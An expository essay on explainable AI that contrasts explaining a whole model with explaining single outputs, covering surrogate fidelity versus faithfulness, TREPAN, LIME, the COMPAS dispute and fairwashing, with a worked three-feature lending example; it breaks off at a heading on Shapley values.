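# Explaining a model and explaining its outputs: how surveys of explainable AI draw the distinction

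## Two questions one can ask about an opaque model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. Work in the field answers two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how a model decides in general, which calls for an explanation that covers any case the model might meet. The second is why a particular input got a particular output, such as why a lender's software turned down one person's application. Answering the second question doesn't require explaining how the software treats other applications.

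Two surveys from 2018 categorize these questions differently. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) separates explaining a whole model from explaining a single outcome. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), which covers deep neural networks, places the question of why a network produced a particular output under "processing". That category also includes some methods for imitating a whole model, so it doesn't match either category in the first survey.

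### What makes a model a black box

A predictive model is a function that takes a description of a case, as a row of values called features, and returns an output, which may be a number or a label such as "approve" or "refuse". In machine learning, a learning algorithm produces this function by fitting it to a table of past cases and their outcomes, so nobody writes it by hand. In the notation of Guidotti and colleagues, the learner turns a dataset into a predictor b, and b turns a new record x into a prediction b(x). The developers then test b on cases kept out of the training data and count how often its predictions match the recorded outcomes.

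A model is a black box when a person can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it turns one into the other. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives two possible causes: the model may be too complicated for anyone to understand, or its owner may keep it secret. ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, is an example of the first. Gilpin and colleagues count about 50 million learned parameters in it and about ten billion arithmetic operations for a single image. Publishing all of them would give a complete explanation that no person could use. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release, is an example of the second. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand the model if the company disclosed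 it.

Disclosure would therefore make COMPAS more transparent but do little for ResNet. Large language models can be opaque in both ways. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) points out that the interfaces to most widely deployed ones reveal, at best, the probabilities of a few likely next tokens (words or pieces of words).

Opaque models are common in finance too. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for the Bank's report *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Among firms using AI or planning to, 34% reported a complete understanding of the AI they used and 46% only a partial one, mainly because they had bought models from outside. The most common type of model was gradient boosting, which usually adds up the outputs of so many small decision trees that the sum is hard to follow, even though each tree is easy to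 read. About 81% of the firms already using AI applied an explainability method. Adoption had risen to 86% by the survey's next edition, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026).

### Explaining afterwards, or building a readable model

Separate software produces a post-hoc explanation of a model that already exists. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) note in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, that this software often needs no knowledge of the model's internals if it can choose the inputs and observe the outputs. It commonly produces a surrogate, which is a simpler, readable model fitted to the original model's outputs.

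The alternative is to build a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a weighted sum of a few features. The model is then its own explanation. Rudin gives an example from the same field as COMPAS. The entire model is a rule that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors at any age, and predicts no arrest otherwise. The CORELS algorithm found this model in data from Broward County, Florida, where the model's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

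Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use readable models, and that these are often no less accurate than black boxes. Her evidence is strongest for tabular data with meaningful columns. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition and told entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well on the data, and that one she co-developed won a prize, so black boxes may be unnecessary at least for lending.

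Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, prefer readable models where feasible, but they accept in *Position* that there is no known way to build a large language model that is readable by design, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. The label "readable by design" can also be wrong, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat it as a claim that needs testing. Their example is attention, the set of weights that control how much each word contributes to the next step of a language network's computation. Researchers had taken these weights for a built-in explanation until others cast doubt on whether they showed what drove the output.

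### A lender's model with three features

A very small model is enough to show the two questions at work. Suppose a lender's model sees three yes/no features of each applicant, written 1 for yes and 0 for no: stable income (x1), low debt (x2) and existing customer (x3). It approves exactly when

x1 AND (x2 OR x3).

There are only eight possible applicants, and the model approves three of them.

| Stable income (x1) | Low debt (x2) | Existing customer (x3) | Output |
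|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

Although the reader can see the rule, the people who want explanations (applicants, a regulator and perhaps the lender's own staff) can only submit an application and read the result.

A regulator might ask how the model decides in general. A good answer would be that it approves applicants who have a stable income and either low debt or an existing account. That rule covers all eight rows. Applicant (1,0,0), who has a stable income but high debt and no account with the lender, asks a narrower question, which is why the model refused them. The answer is that they have neither low debt nor an account, and either one would have been enough. This answer doesn't cover people without a stable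 income, because this applicant has one. The model also refuses applicant (0,1,1), but because that applicant has no stable income.

Anyone who knows the true rule can use it to work out the answer for each applicant. Doing this with a surrogate is less reliable. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a bank of questions that users ask about AI systems, including "How" questions about the system's logic and "Why" questions about a single prediction, and matched explanation methods to them. They list a decision tree that approximates the whole model as mainly an answer to "How". It can sometimes answer "Why" too, but they warn that the approximation may not cover the case someone is asking about.

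### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

How good an explanation is depends on whether one measures its accuracy, fidelity or faithfulness. Accuracy is agreement with the truth, in this case whether the applicant would repay. Fidelity is how often, or how closely, a surrogate's outputs match those of the black box on a stated set of inputs. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects the way the model reaches its output.

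Accuracy and fidelity differ even in the lender's case. Suppose the applicants who would repay are exactly the four with a stable income. The model refuses (1,0,0), so it is wrong about one applicant in eight. One surrogate, rule A, approves everyone with a stable income. Another, rule B, approves everyone with a stable income and low debt.

| | Agrees with the lender's model | Agrees with the truth |
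|---|---|---|
| Lender's model | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Rule A: stable income | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Rule B: stable income and low debt | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The two rules have the same fidelity, but Rule A is more accurate than the model and the other rule is less accurate. Rule A would be the better way to lend money, but it can't explain why the model refused applicant (1,0,0), because it approves that applicant. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a method should be able to explain a model's wrong predictions just as well as its right ones, so a test of faithfulness should not reward an explanation for matching the correct answer.

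A rule's score also depends on the inputs used to test it. Rule A's score of 7 out of 8 counts each possible applicant once. If 40% of the lender's real applicants were like (1,0,0), where rule A and the model disagree, the two would agree on only 60% of real applicants.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a gap between fidelity and accuracy in real data on medical insurance costs. He measured both with R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for, where 1 is a perfect score. A neural network scored 0.87 on the actual costs, and a linear model fitted to the same costs scored 0.78. He then fitted a second linear model, the surrogate, to the network's outputs. It scored 0.92 against those outputs but only 0.67 on the actual costs, worse than the first linear model. This is one network on one dataset, but the result is not very surprising, because the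 surrogate was trained only to match the network's outputs.

Faithfulness is harder to establish, because two rules can produce the same outputs in different ways. Suppose the lender's form also records whether the applicant holds the lender's debit card, a field the model doesn't use, and that all existing customers hold one and nobody else does. The rule "stable income, and either low debt or a debit card" then matches the model on every applicant, so its fidelity is perfect. But it is false as an account of how the model works, and an auditor who trusted it would report that the lender bases decisions on whether applicants hold the card.

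Rudin thinks that something like this happened with COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, with race among the features, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and COMPAS does not seem to be linear, so a model that includes race could reproduce many of the scores even if COMPAS does not use race as an input. Rudin does not show that COMPAS ignores race, only that the linear model could not establish whether COMPAS uses it. Her objection does not apply to ProPublica's other finding, cited by Guidotti and colleagues, that Black people who did not reoffend were classed as high risk twice as often as white people who did not, because that finding concerns only the outputs.

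Language models give some sense of how wide the gap can be. To study when one model can stand in for another, Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven of them on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. They measured how strongly each model leaned towards yes, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how far the answer moved. Between pairs of models, the median agreement (a squared correlation, where 1 is perfect) was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences. So a model can predict another's answers fairly well but still be a poor guide to which sentences produced them. Part of the higher figure comes from both models giving the right answer. The difference between the two figures narrowed when the researchers took that into account, and reversed on questions that both models got right.

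Many writers treat fidelity and faithfulness as the same thing. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives "faithfulness" as another name for fidelity. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, classifies the comparison of a surrogate's outputs with the black box's under fidelity and calls it "Output Faithfulness". *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) also lists measures of faithfulness under fidelity. The habit is understandable, because a surrogate that gives a different output from the model cannot be a faithful account of that output. Low fidelity therefore counts against faithfulness, but high fidelity does not establish it, as the debit card example shows.

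People also conflate the two questions for a practical reason. Anyone who can query the model can count how often an explanation agrees with the model's outputs, but faithfulness has no agreed test. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model or region of inputs. Progress on definitions has been slow. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. When the same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods, nearly a quarter said they had either not checked faithfulness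 or assumed it.

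## Explaining a whole model by imitating it

The usual way to explain how a model decides in general is to build a global surrogate, a readable model meant to give the same output as the black box on every relevant input. Guidotti and colleagues make this the meaning of "model explanation". Their Definition 1 starts from a black box b and a dataset D of records and labels. Explaining b means finding a procedure f that takes both and returns a readable global predictor c:

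f(b, D) = c, where c mimics b.

The definition also requires a function ε that turns this predictor into a set of explanations E that a person can understand:

ε(c) = E.

If c is a decision tree, E can be the tree itself or a list of if-then rules, one for each path from the top of the tree to the bottom.

The definition doesn't set a minimum level of agreement for c to count as mimicking b, so surrogates that match 75% and 99% of b's outputs could both qualify. It also defines E as an account of the logic behind c and doesn't require b to follow the same logic, so a surrogate needs fidelity but not faithfulness.

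### Fitting a surrogate

Guidotti and colleagues call the common procedure reverse engineering, because it works from the black box's inputs and outputs alone. It has four steps:

1. Collect a set of inputs, which can be real records, random alterations of them, or invented ones.
2. Run the black box on each input and record its output as the label.
3. Train a readable model on these labelled inputs.
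4. Run both models on fresh inputs to measure the surrogate's fidelity.

Because the labels come from the black box and not from recorded outcomes, the surrogate learns the black box's mistakes along with its correct answers. In step 3, 19 of the 22 methods that the survey lists under model explanation return trees or rules, and the other three return an importance score for each feature.

The survey sets aside two practical questions because it found too little research on them. One is whether the person fitting the surrogate can query the black box freely or has only a fixed set of past decisions. The other is whether they know all the features the black box uses. Both matter in the dispute over COMPAS, described below.

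### TREPAN

The idea of approximating a neural network with a single tree goes back to 1996, when Craven and Shavlik introduced the TREPAN algorithm in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm repeatedly splits the training records into smaller groups, each time with a question about one feature, so it has to choose the questions near the bottom of the tree based on very few records. TREPAN avoids this by querying the network for more labels. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each split.

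TREPAN makes a new example for a node in the tree by drawing each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, keeping only values consistent with the path to that node. It draws each feature separately, so an example may combine values that rarely occur together in real records.

TREPAN also chooses where to grow the tree next. It scores each node n that it could expand as

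reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. Suppose 40% of inputs reach one node and the tree agrees with the network on 90% of them, while 10% reach another node and the tree agrees on half. The scores are 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN expands the less visited node first.

Its splits can be "m-of-n" conditions, which hold when at least m of n listed statements are true. With these conditions, a tree needs only two splits to express all of the lender's model from the previous section, one on whether the applicant has a stable income and one on whether they have at least one of low debt and an existing account. TREPAN stops splitting a node once it is highly likely that almost all examples there belong to one class. It stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit,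 which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes, the nodes where the tree splits.

They tested the algorithm on four datasets and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 internal nodes | TREPAN internal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
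| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The trees were small and agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test examples. They were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every dataset, although the difference on the promoters dataset was not statistically significant. Imitation doesn't always improve accuracy, as Eshbaugh's insurance example showed. TREPAN probably benefits from its extra queries, which give it much more labelled data than C4.5 has.

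The node counts make TREPAN's trees look somewhat simpler than they are, because one m-of-n split can contain several conditions. When Craven and Shavlik counted every condition, the TREPAN trees had more than the C4.5 trees on three of the four datasets, though only slightly more on voting. The networks were tiny by current standards, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units.

### Looking inside the black box

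TREPAN needs only the network's predictions, so it would work just as well on any other kind of classifier. Guidotti and colleagues call methods like this generalizable, and contrast them with methods that depend on the internals of one type of model. For example, some methods for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, group the trees by similarity and present a typical tree from each group. These methods don't work on a neural network because it has no trees to compare.

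Gilpin and colleagues' survey covers DeepRED, a method of this second kind for deep networks. DeepRED describes the units in each layer with rules about the layer before, then combines the rules layer by layer until they connect the network's inputs to its output. Its trees can follow the network closely, but they can become very large, and building them takes a lot of time and memory. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik complained of similar problems with earlier extraction methods. Many needed a special network design or training procedure, and others assumed that each hidden unit behaves roughly like an on/off switch and tended to produce rule sets too complex to understand.

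A method that uses a network's internals gets some evidence about how the network computes its output, which queries alone can't provide. But using internals is demanding, and query-only methods remain in use. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) trained networks on people's preferences among recipes from an Italian cooking site, then imitated them with ILASP, a system that learns logical rules. They queried the networks on sampled recipes and did not need the original training data. ILASP's running time grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, so they first compressed the recipe features into fewer dimensions, which raised fidelity and cut running time even in their worst cases. They define an explanation as a simple model that approximates the black box with high fidelity on a suitable region of inputs, which is close to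 what Guidotti and colleagues proposed eight years earlier.

### Four rules with the same fidelity

The lender's model is small enough that we can check every possible surrogate. Rules A and B from the previous section each agree with the model on 7 of the 8 possible applicants. So do rule C, which requires a stable income and an existing account, and rule D, which approves anyone with at least two of the three features.

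| Surrogate | Applicant it gets wrong | Why it approves applicant (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: stable income | (1,0,0) | Stable income |
| Rule B: stable income and low debt | (1,0,1) | Stable income and low debt |
| Rule C: stable income and existing customer | (1,1,0) | Stable income and an account |
| Rule D: at least two of the three | (0,1,1) | Any two of the features |

Each rule makes its one mistake on a different applicant. Even where all four are right, as with applicant (1,1,1), their reasons differ. Someone who fitted only one rule would report 87.5% fidelity and have no sign that the other three exist.

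The rules also lead to different advice. Applicant (0,1,0) has low debt but neither a stable income nor an account, and every rule correctly refuses them. Under rule D, they could get a loan by opening an account, but the real model would still refuse them because they lack a stable income.

### From agreement to understanding

Using a surrogate as an explanation relies on the reasoning that, because the surrogate agrees with the model and a person understands the surrogate, the person also understands the model.

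The second premise gets less testing than one might expect. Craven and Shavlik used the size of a tree as a stand-in for how easy it is to understand, and most later work does something similar. Guidotti and colleagues found no paper in their survey with real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation. Researchers could fix this, though, and a tree with ten questions is surely easier to read than a network.

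The first premise depends on which inputs are used to measure agreement. Suppose that none of the lender's real applicants has low debt and an account but no stable income. Rule D then agrees with the model on every real applicant, so its measured fidelity is 100%. The advice to applicant (0,1,0) is still wrong, because following it would give them the combination missing from the test. Invented inputs like TREPAN's would reveal the error, but they can also lower a surrogate's score for mistakes on cases that never arise. Past applicants may be enough if the explanation is only meant to describe past decisions, but if it is used to advise applicants on what to change, the test inputs need to cover those changes.

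A single fidelity figure also does not show where the disagreements are. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) present a tool for querying decision trees, including surrogate trees, and warn that its answers apply to the black box only if the surrogate's fidelity is high enough. They define fidelity separately for each leaf (an end point of the tree) as the estimated probability that the black box gives the same output there. Rule A has two leaves, and it matches the lender's model on all four applicants without a stable income and on three of the four with one. A user can therefore rely on its refusals completely, but should expect one approval in four to differ from the model's decision if all applicants are equally common.

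The conclusion also needs a third premise, that the model reaches its outputs in the same way as the surrogate. For the debit card rule in the previous section, the first two premises are true but the third is false. Testing more real applicants wouldn't reveal the difference, but testing an invented one with a card and no account would, if the tester can submit such a case.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

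Rudin attacks the argument at both points, starting with fidelity. She claims that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the explanation or the black box.

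This is right about perfect surrogates. If a short rule reproduces a complicated model exactly, the lender should use the rule. The 90% argument is weaker, because anyone who has the black box's output for a case can run the surrogate on the same case and see whether the two agree. Applicant (1,0,0) would find that rule A approves them and the lender doesn't, and could disregard rule A. The dangerous cases are those where the surrogate gives the right output for the wrong reason, because this check can't detect them.

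A common reply to Rudin is that science is full of useful explanations that are strictly false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. Real molecules do, but the law still helps explain why a sealed container of gas builds up pressure when heated. On this view a surrogate is an idealisation, and its errors are acceptable because they come from making it simple enough to understand.

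I think this comparison answers the 90% argument but leaves the deeper problem standing.

The ideal gas law is useful because physicists know what it leaves out and when that starts to matter, for instance at high pressure. A surrogate can be useful in the same way if it comes with information about where it fails, such as the fidelity of each leaf. But the debit card rule replaces a feature that the lender's model uses with one that it doesn't, so it isn't a simplified version of that model. The substitution can't be detected from the outputs on real applicants.

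In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) use "surrogate" for a fast emulator of a slow simulation, such as a model of airflow, and distinguish it from the readable proxies of explainable AI. An engineer can use an emulator to search through thousands of designs as long as its outputs are close enough to the simulation's. Palar, Saves and colleagues warn that the emulator, often a black box itself, can obscure how the inputs drive the physical result. Close outputs are enough for this purpose because the engineer wants them quickly and can consult the simulation's own equations or rules to understand the mechanism.

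### The dispute over COMPAS

Rudin's main example of agreement reached for the wrong reasons is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, outlined in the previous section. The journalists couldn't query COMPAS, so they used past scores from a public records request in Broward County.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of an outcome from a weighted sum of features. The outcome was a medium or high risk score rather than a low one, and the features included race, age, sex, prior offences and whether the person reoffended within two years. In the regression, which covered 6,172 defendants, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other things being equal. The published coefficients give that figure for one profile, a man aged 25 to 45 on a felony charge with no prior or later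 offences. His chance of a higher score is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black. In its main article, ProPublica described this as a test that "isolated the effect of race". Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS from data on the same county. The company's documentation presents the score as a weighted sum in which each extra year of age has the same effect. If so, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors, would fall along a straight line. Instead, the lowest general score drops by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

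The researchers then subtracted this age effect and trained four types of model to predict the rest of the score, with and without race as a feature. Adding race reduced the typical error by only 1.5% to 2.7%. So for each surrogate that used race, another without it predicted almost as well, as with the lender's rival rules. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after allowing for age and criminal history.

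Their reconstruction also has weaknesses. They had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. They also criticise ProPublica for using a linear term for age, but ProPublica's published table puts age into three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The objection is therefore less precise, but it still applies, because COMPAS scores fall considerably between 25 and 45 and Black defendants in the data tend to be younger. Race could still pick up some of the effect of age within a band.

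Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description for practitioners. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answer that the formula is an equation, and that Northpointe's reply seems to confirm that COMPAS transforms age in some undisclosed way.

Rudin credits criminologists with identifying the flaw in ProPublica's reasoning, but their published criticism is mostly about other things. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp's objections in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* include that ProPublica studied pretrial defendants, for whom the recidivism scales were not designed, and that a racial difference in average scores doesn't prove a test is biased. They instead checked whether a score predicts rearrest equally well for both groups. Among defendants rated high risk, 73% of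 white and 75% of Black defendants were rearrested. These rates are evidence about what the scores predict, but not about how COMPAS calculates them.

Surrogates can still be good audit tools if the auditor says what the surrogate is meant to test. ProPublica wrote in its methodology that the regression was meant to test for racial disparities in the scores after controlling for other factors. A regression can do that without copying COMPAS's formula if its controls are adequate. It can't establish that COMPAS uses race, which is how many readers would understand "isolated the effect of race". The reconstruction by Rudin and colleagues is also an audit of this kind. To cast doubt on the documentation, they only needed to show that a straight line didn't fit the lowest scores, which they could do without knowing the correct formula.

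Rudin would rename surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends", since they describe how outputs vary with features. She also suggests a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well.

### Fairwashing

A company facing an audit may prefer a flattering surrogate to an accurate one. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the title term as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They built an algorithm, LaundryML, to show how easily a company could do this.

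LaundryML searches for short rule lists that imitate a black box, and it prefers those that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × length.

Unfairness here is the difference between the shares of two groups that get the favourable prediction. The setting β controls how much fidelity can be lost to reduce that difference, and λ controls how strongly the search favours short lists. The algorithm produces many candidates, and the company picks the one it prefers.

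The researchers trained random forests on two datasets to act as the unfair black boxes. One predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000, and the other predicted reoffending from ProPublica's data. They then chose the rule list with the highest fidelity among those at most half as unfair as the forest.

| Dataset | Unfairness of the black box | Unfairness of the chosen surrogate | Fidelity of the surrogate |
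|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| ProPublica | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

The income result is more worrying because the surrogate halves the apparent gap while disagreeing with the black box on only about one person in eleven. An auditing tool that ranks features by influence put sex second for the black box and last for the surrogate. By contrast, the ProPublica surrogate disagrees with its black box on one person in four, which should make an auditor suspicious. A low unfairness figure means little unless fidelity is also high, since a rule that refuses everybody has no gap.

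The lender could do the same thing with no special software. Suppose a regulator suspects it of favouring existing customers. Counting each possible applicant once, the model approves two of the four existing customers and one of the four others, a gap of 0.25. Rule B agrees with the model on seven of the eight applicants, doesn't mention accounts, and approves one applicant in each group. The lender could publish rule B, report its fidelity truthfully, and appear to treat both groups alike. Explanations of single decisions can mislead in a similar way. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group but tells a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have got them the loan.

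Testing the surrogate on people whose data the company didn't use to build it may not expose fairwashing. Fidelity tended to be slightly lower for such people in the 2019 experiments. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that fairwashed surrogates can also rationalise a black box's later decisions and transfer from one black box to another. The researchers expect fairwashing to be difficult to detect in practice.

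They propose measuring the risk by finding the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates. An auditor who can query the model would do this without relying on the company's explanation. For the lender, rules A and B have no gap between existing customers and others, while rules C and D have a gap of 0.5, twice the true figure. With a range that wide, the regulator can learn almost nothing from a fidelity of 87.5% about whether the lender favours its existing customers. The regulator would do better to measure the gap directly from the model's outputs, which takes eight queries and no surrogate.

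## Explaining a single outcome

Guidotti and colleagues use the term "outcome explanation" for explaining one output, such as the lender's refusal of applicant (1,0,0). Their Definition 2 keeps the black box b, dataset D and procedure f of Definition 1, but the readable predictor c now only has to be local:

f(b, D) = c, where c is a local predictor that mimics b.

A second function takes the black box, the local predictor and the record x, and returns an explanation e for that record:

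ε(b, c, x) = e.

If c is a decision tree, e can be the single path that x follows through it.

The definition therefore still requires a surrogate, and the only change is that the surrogate is allowed to be wrong about cases far from x. The definition doesn't specify how near to x a case must be to count, and x isn't an input of f. Each method needs its own standard of nearness, and the choice can change the explanation completely.

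### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a new surrogate for every output it explains. It has five steps:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make altered copies of the input by switching off randomly chosen parts.
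3. Run the black box on each copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit a weighted sum of at most K parts to the recorded outputs, so that mistakes on close copies cost more. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the readable model g that minimises

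L(b, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (b(z) − g(z′))².

Here z′ is the list of parts still present in copy z. L measures how badly g fits the black box near the input, and Ω penalises g's complexity. When g is a weighted sum, Ω is infinite if more than K weights are nonzero. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so LIME first picks K parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

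One of the paper's examples shows why a single explanation can be useful. A model sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME's explanation for one post gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The model had learned a quirk of the dataset that no one could have detected from its accuracy alone.

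Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two cases where LIME fails. Switching patches of an image on and off can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is in every patch. And if the black box is far from linear even close to the input, no weighted sum will fit it well. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the user the result.

### One applicant, two neighbourhoods

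A stripped-down version of LIME, with no closeness weights and no limit on the number of features, is enough to show how much the neighbourhood matters. Fitting a weighted sum to the lender's decisions on all eight possible applicants (1 for approve, 0 for refuse) gives

−1/4 + 3/4 × income + 1/4 × low debt + 1/4 × account.

Stable income has three times the weight of either of the other two features. For applicant (1,0,0), the sum is 1/2, but the model outputs 0.

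Now fit the sum only to this applicant and the three who differ from them in one feature. The model refuses (1,0,0) and (0,0,0), and approves (1,1,0) and (1,0,1). The sum that fits is

0 × income + 1 × low debt + 1 × account,

and it matches the model on all four. Income has gone from the heaviest feature to an irrelevant one.

Both calculations are correct. Across all applicants, income matters most because nobody gets a loan without it. For this applicant, losing their income would change nothing, since the lender already refuses them, while low debt or an account would get them approved. The second calculation is better for this applicant but works poorly for others. It would approve (0,1,0), who has no stable income, and it gives (1,1,1) an impossible score of 2.

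Other neighbourhoods lie between these two. Suppose the altered copies change each feature independently with probability q. Income then has weight 2q − q², and the other two features each have weight (1 − q)². At q = 1/2 these are the weights from all eight applicants, and as q shrinks towards zero they approach 0, 1 and 1. The three weights are equal when q is about 0.29. Someone who accepts a software package's default width is therefore also choosing which feature comes out as most important, probably without knowing it.

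*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) shows that the apparent direction of an effect can also change with the range of inputs used to estimate it. The paper fits straight lines to a curved score around one point. Depending on the range, the line slopes up, suggesting that raising the input raises the score, or down, suggesting that raising it lowers the score.

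For images, the explanation also depends on how the explainer hides parts of the picture. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, took a photograph that a network classified as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. They hid all but one of its patches by filling each hidden patch with its own average colour, as LIME does, and the network still gave 77%. When they used black instead, the probability fell to 9%. The average colours had left enough of the picture for the network to recognise the dog, so an explainer that used them would underestimate how much the hidden patches matter.

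*Regional Explanations* (2026) lists random variation between runs among LIME's weaknesses. Drawing more altered copies of the input reduces this variation but doesn't fix a badly chosen fit. On four benchmarks in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), two competing methods had lower error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000.

### Fit near the explained point

A surrogate can fit a neighbourhood well on average and still fit poorly at its centre, the point being explained. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, tested this on a neural network trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. He picked 50 points where the network was almost undecided. Around each one he drew 3,000 random perturbations to fit a logistic surrogate and another 4,500 to test it.

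The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.1094 near the explained point and 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood. Only 4.3% of the test perturbations fell in the inner region, so the overall figure mostly reflects inputs further out. The surrogates were ordinary logistic fits without LIME's closeness weights. Points on a model's boundary are probably harder to fit than most, but borderline applicants also have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

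Perturbing a record can also produce one that could never exist. Burger added Gaussian noise to five numerical features of US census records, and about 73% of the results were physically impossible, mostly because they had a negative capital gain or capital loss. When both are zero, the noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. But the rate depends heavily on the features. LIME's own sampler produced physically impossible records only 0.2% of the time on six census features that left out capital gains and losses.

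In a third experiment, Burger explained a random forest's output for each of 250 people, using those six features. He compared LIME's sampler with a version that drew whole records from real people similar to the person in question. The two versions ranked different features first in 90% of cases. On nearby real people, LIME's squared error was 0.017 and the other version's was 0.006. The samplers differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference caused these results.

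A smaller change poses a greater problem for choosing between explanations by their fit. When Burger shuffled the feature values among the real records, the top feature changed in 20% of cases, while the error barely changed. Even drawing a second sample from the same records changed the top feature in 8% of cases. Surrogates that fit about equally well can give different reasons, as the four rival rules for the lender's model did.

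### Shapley values and SHAP

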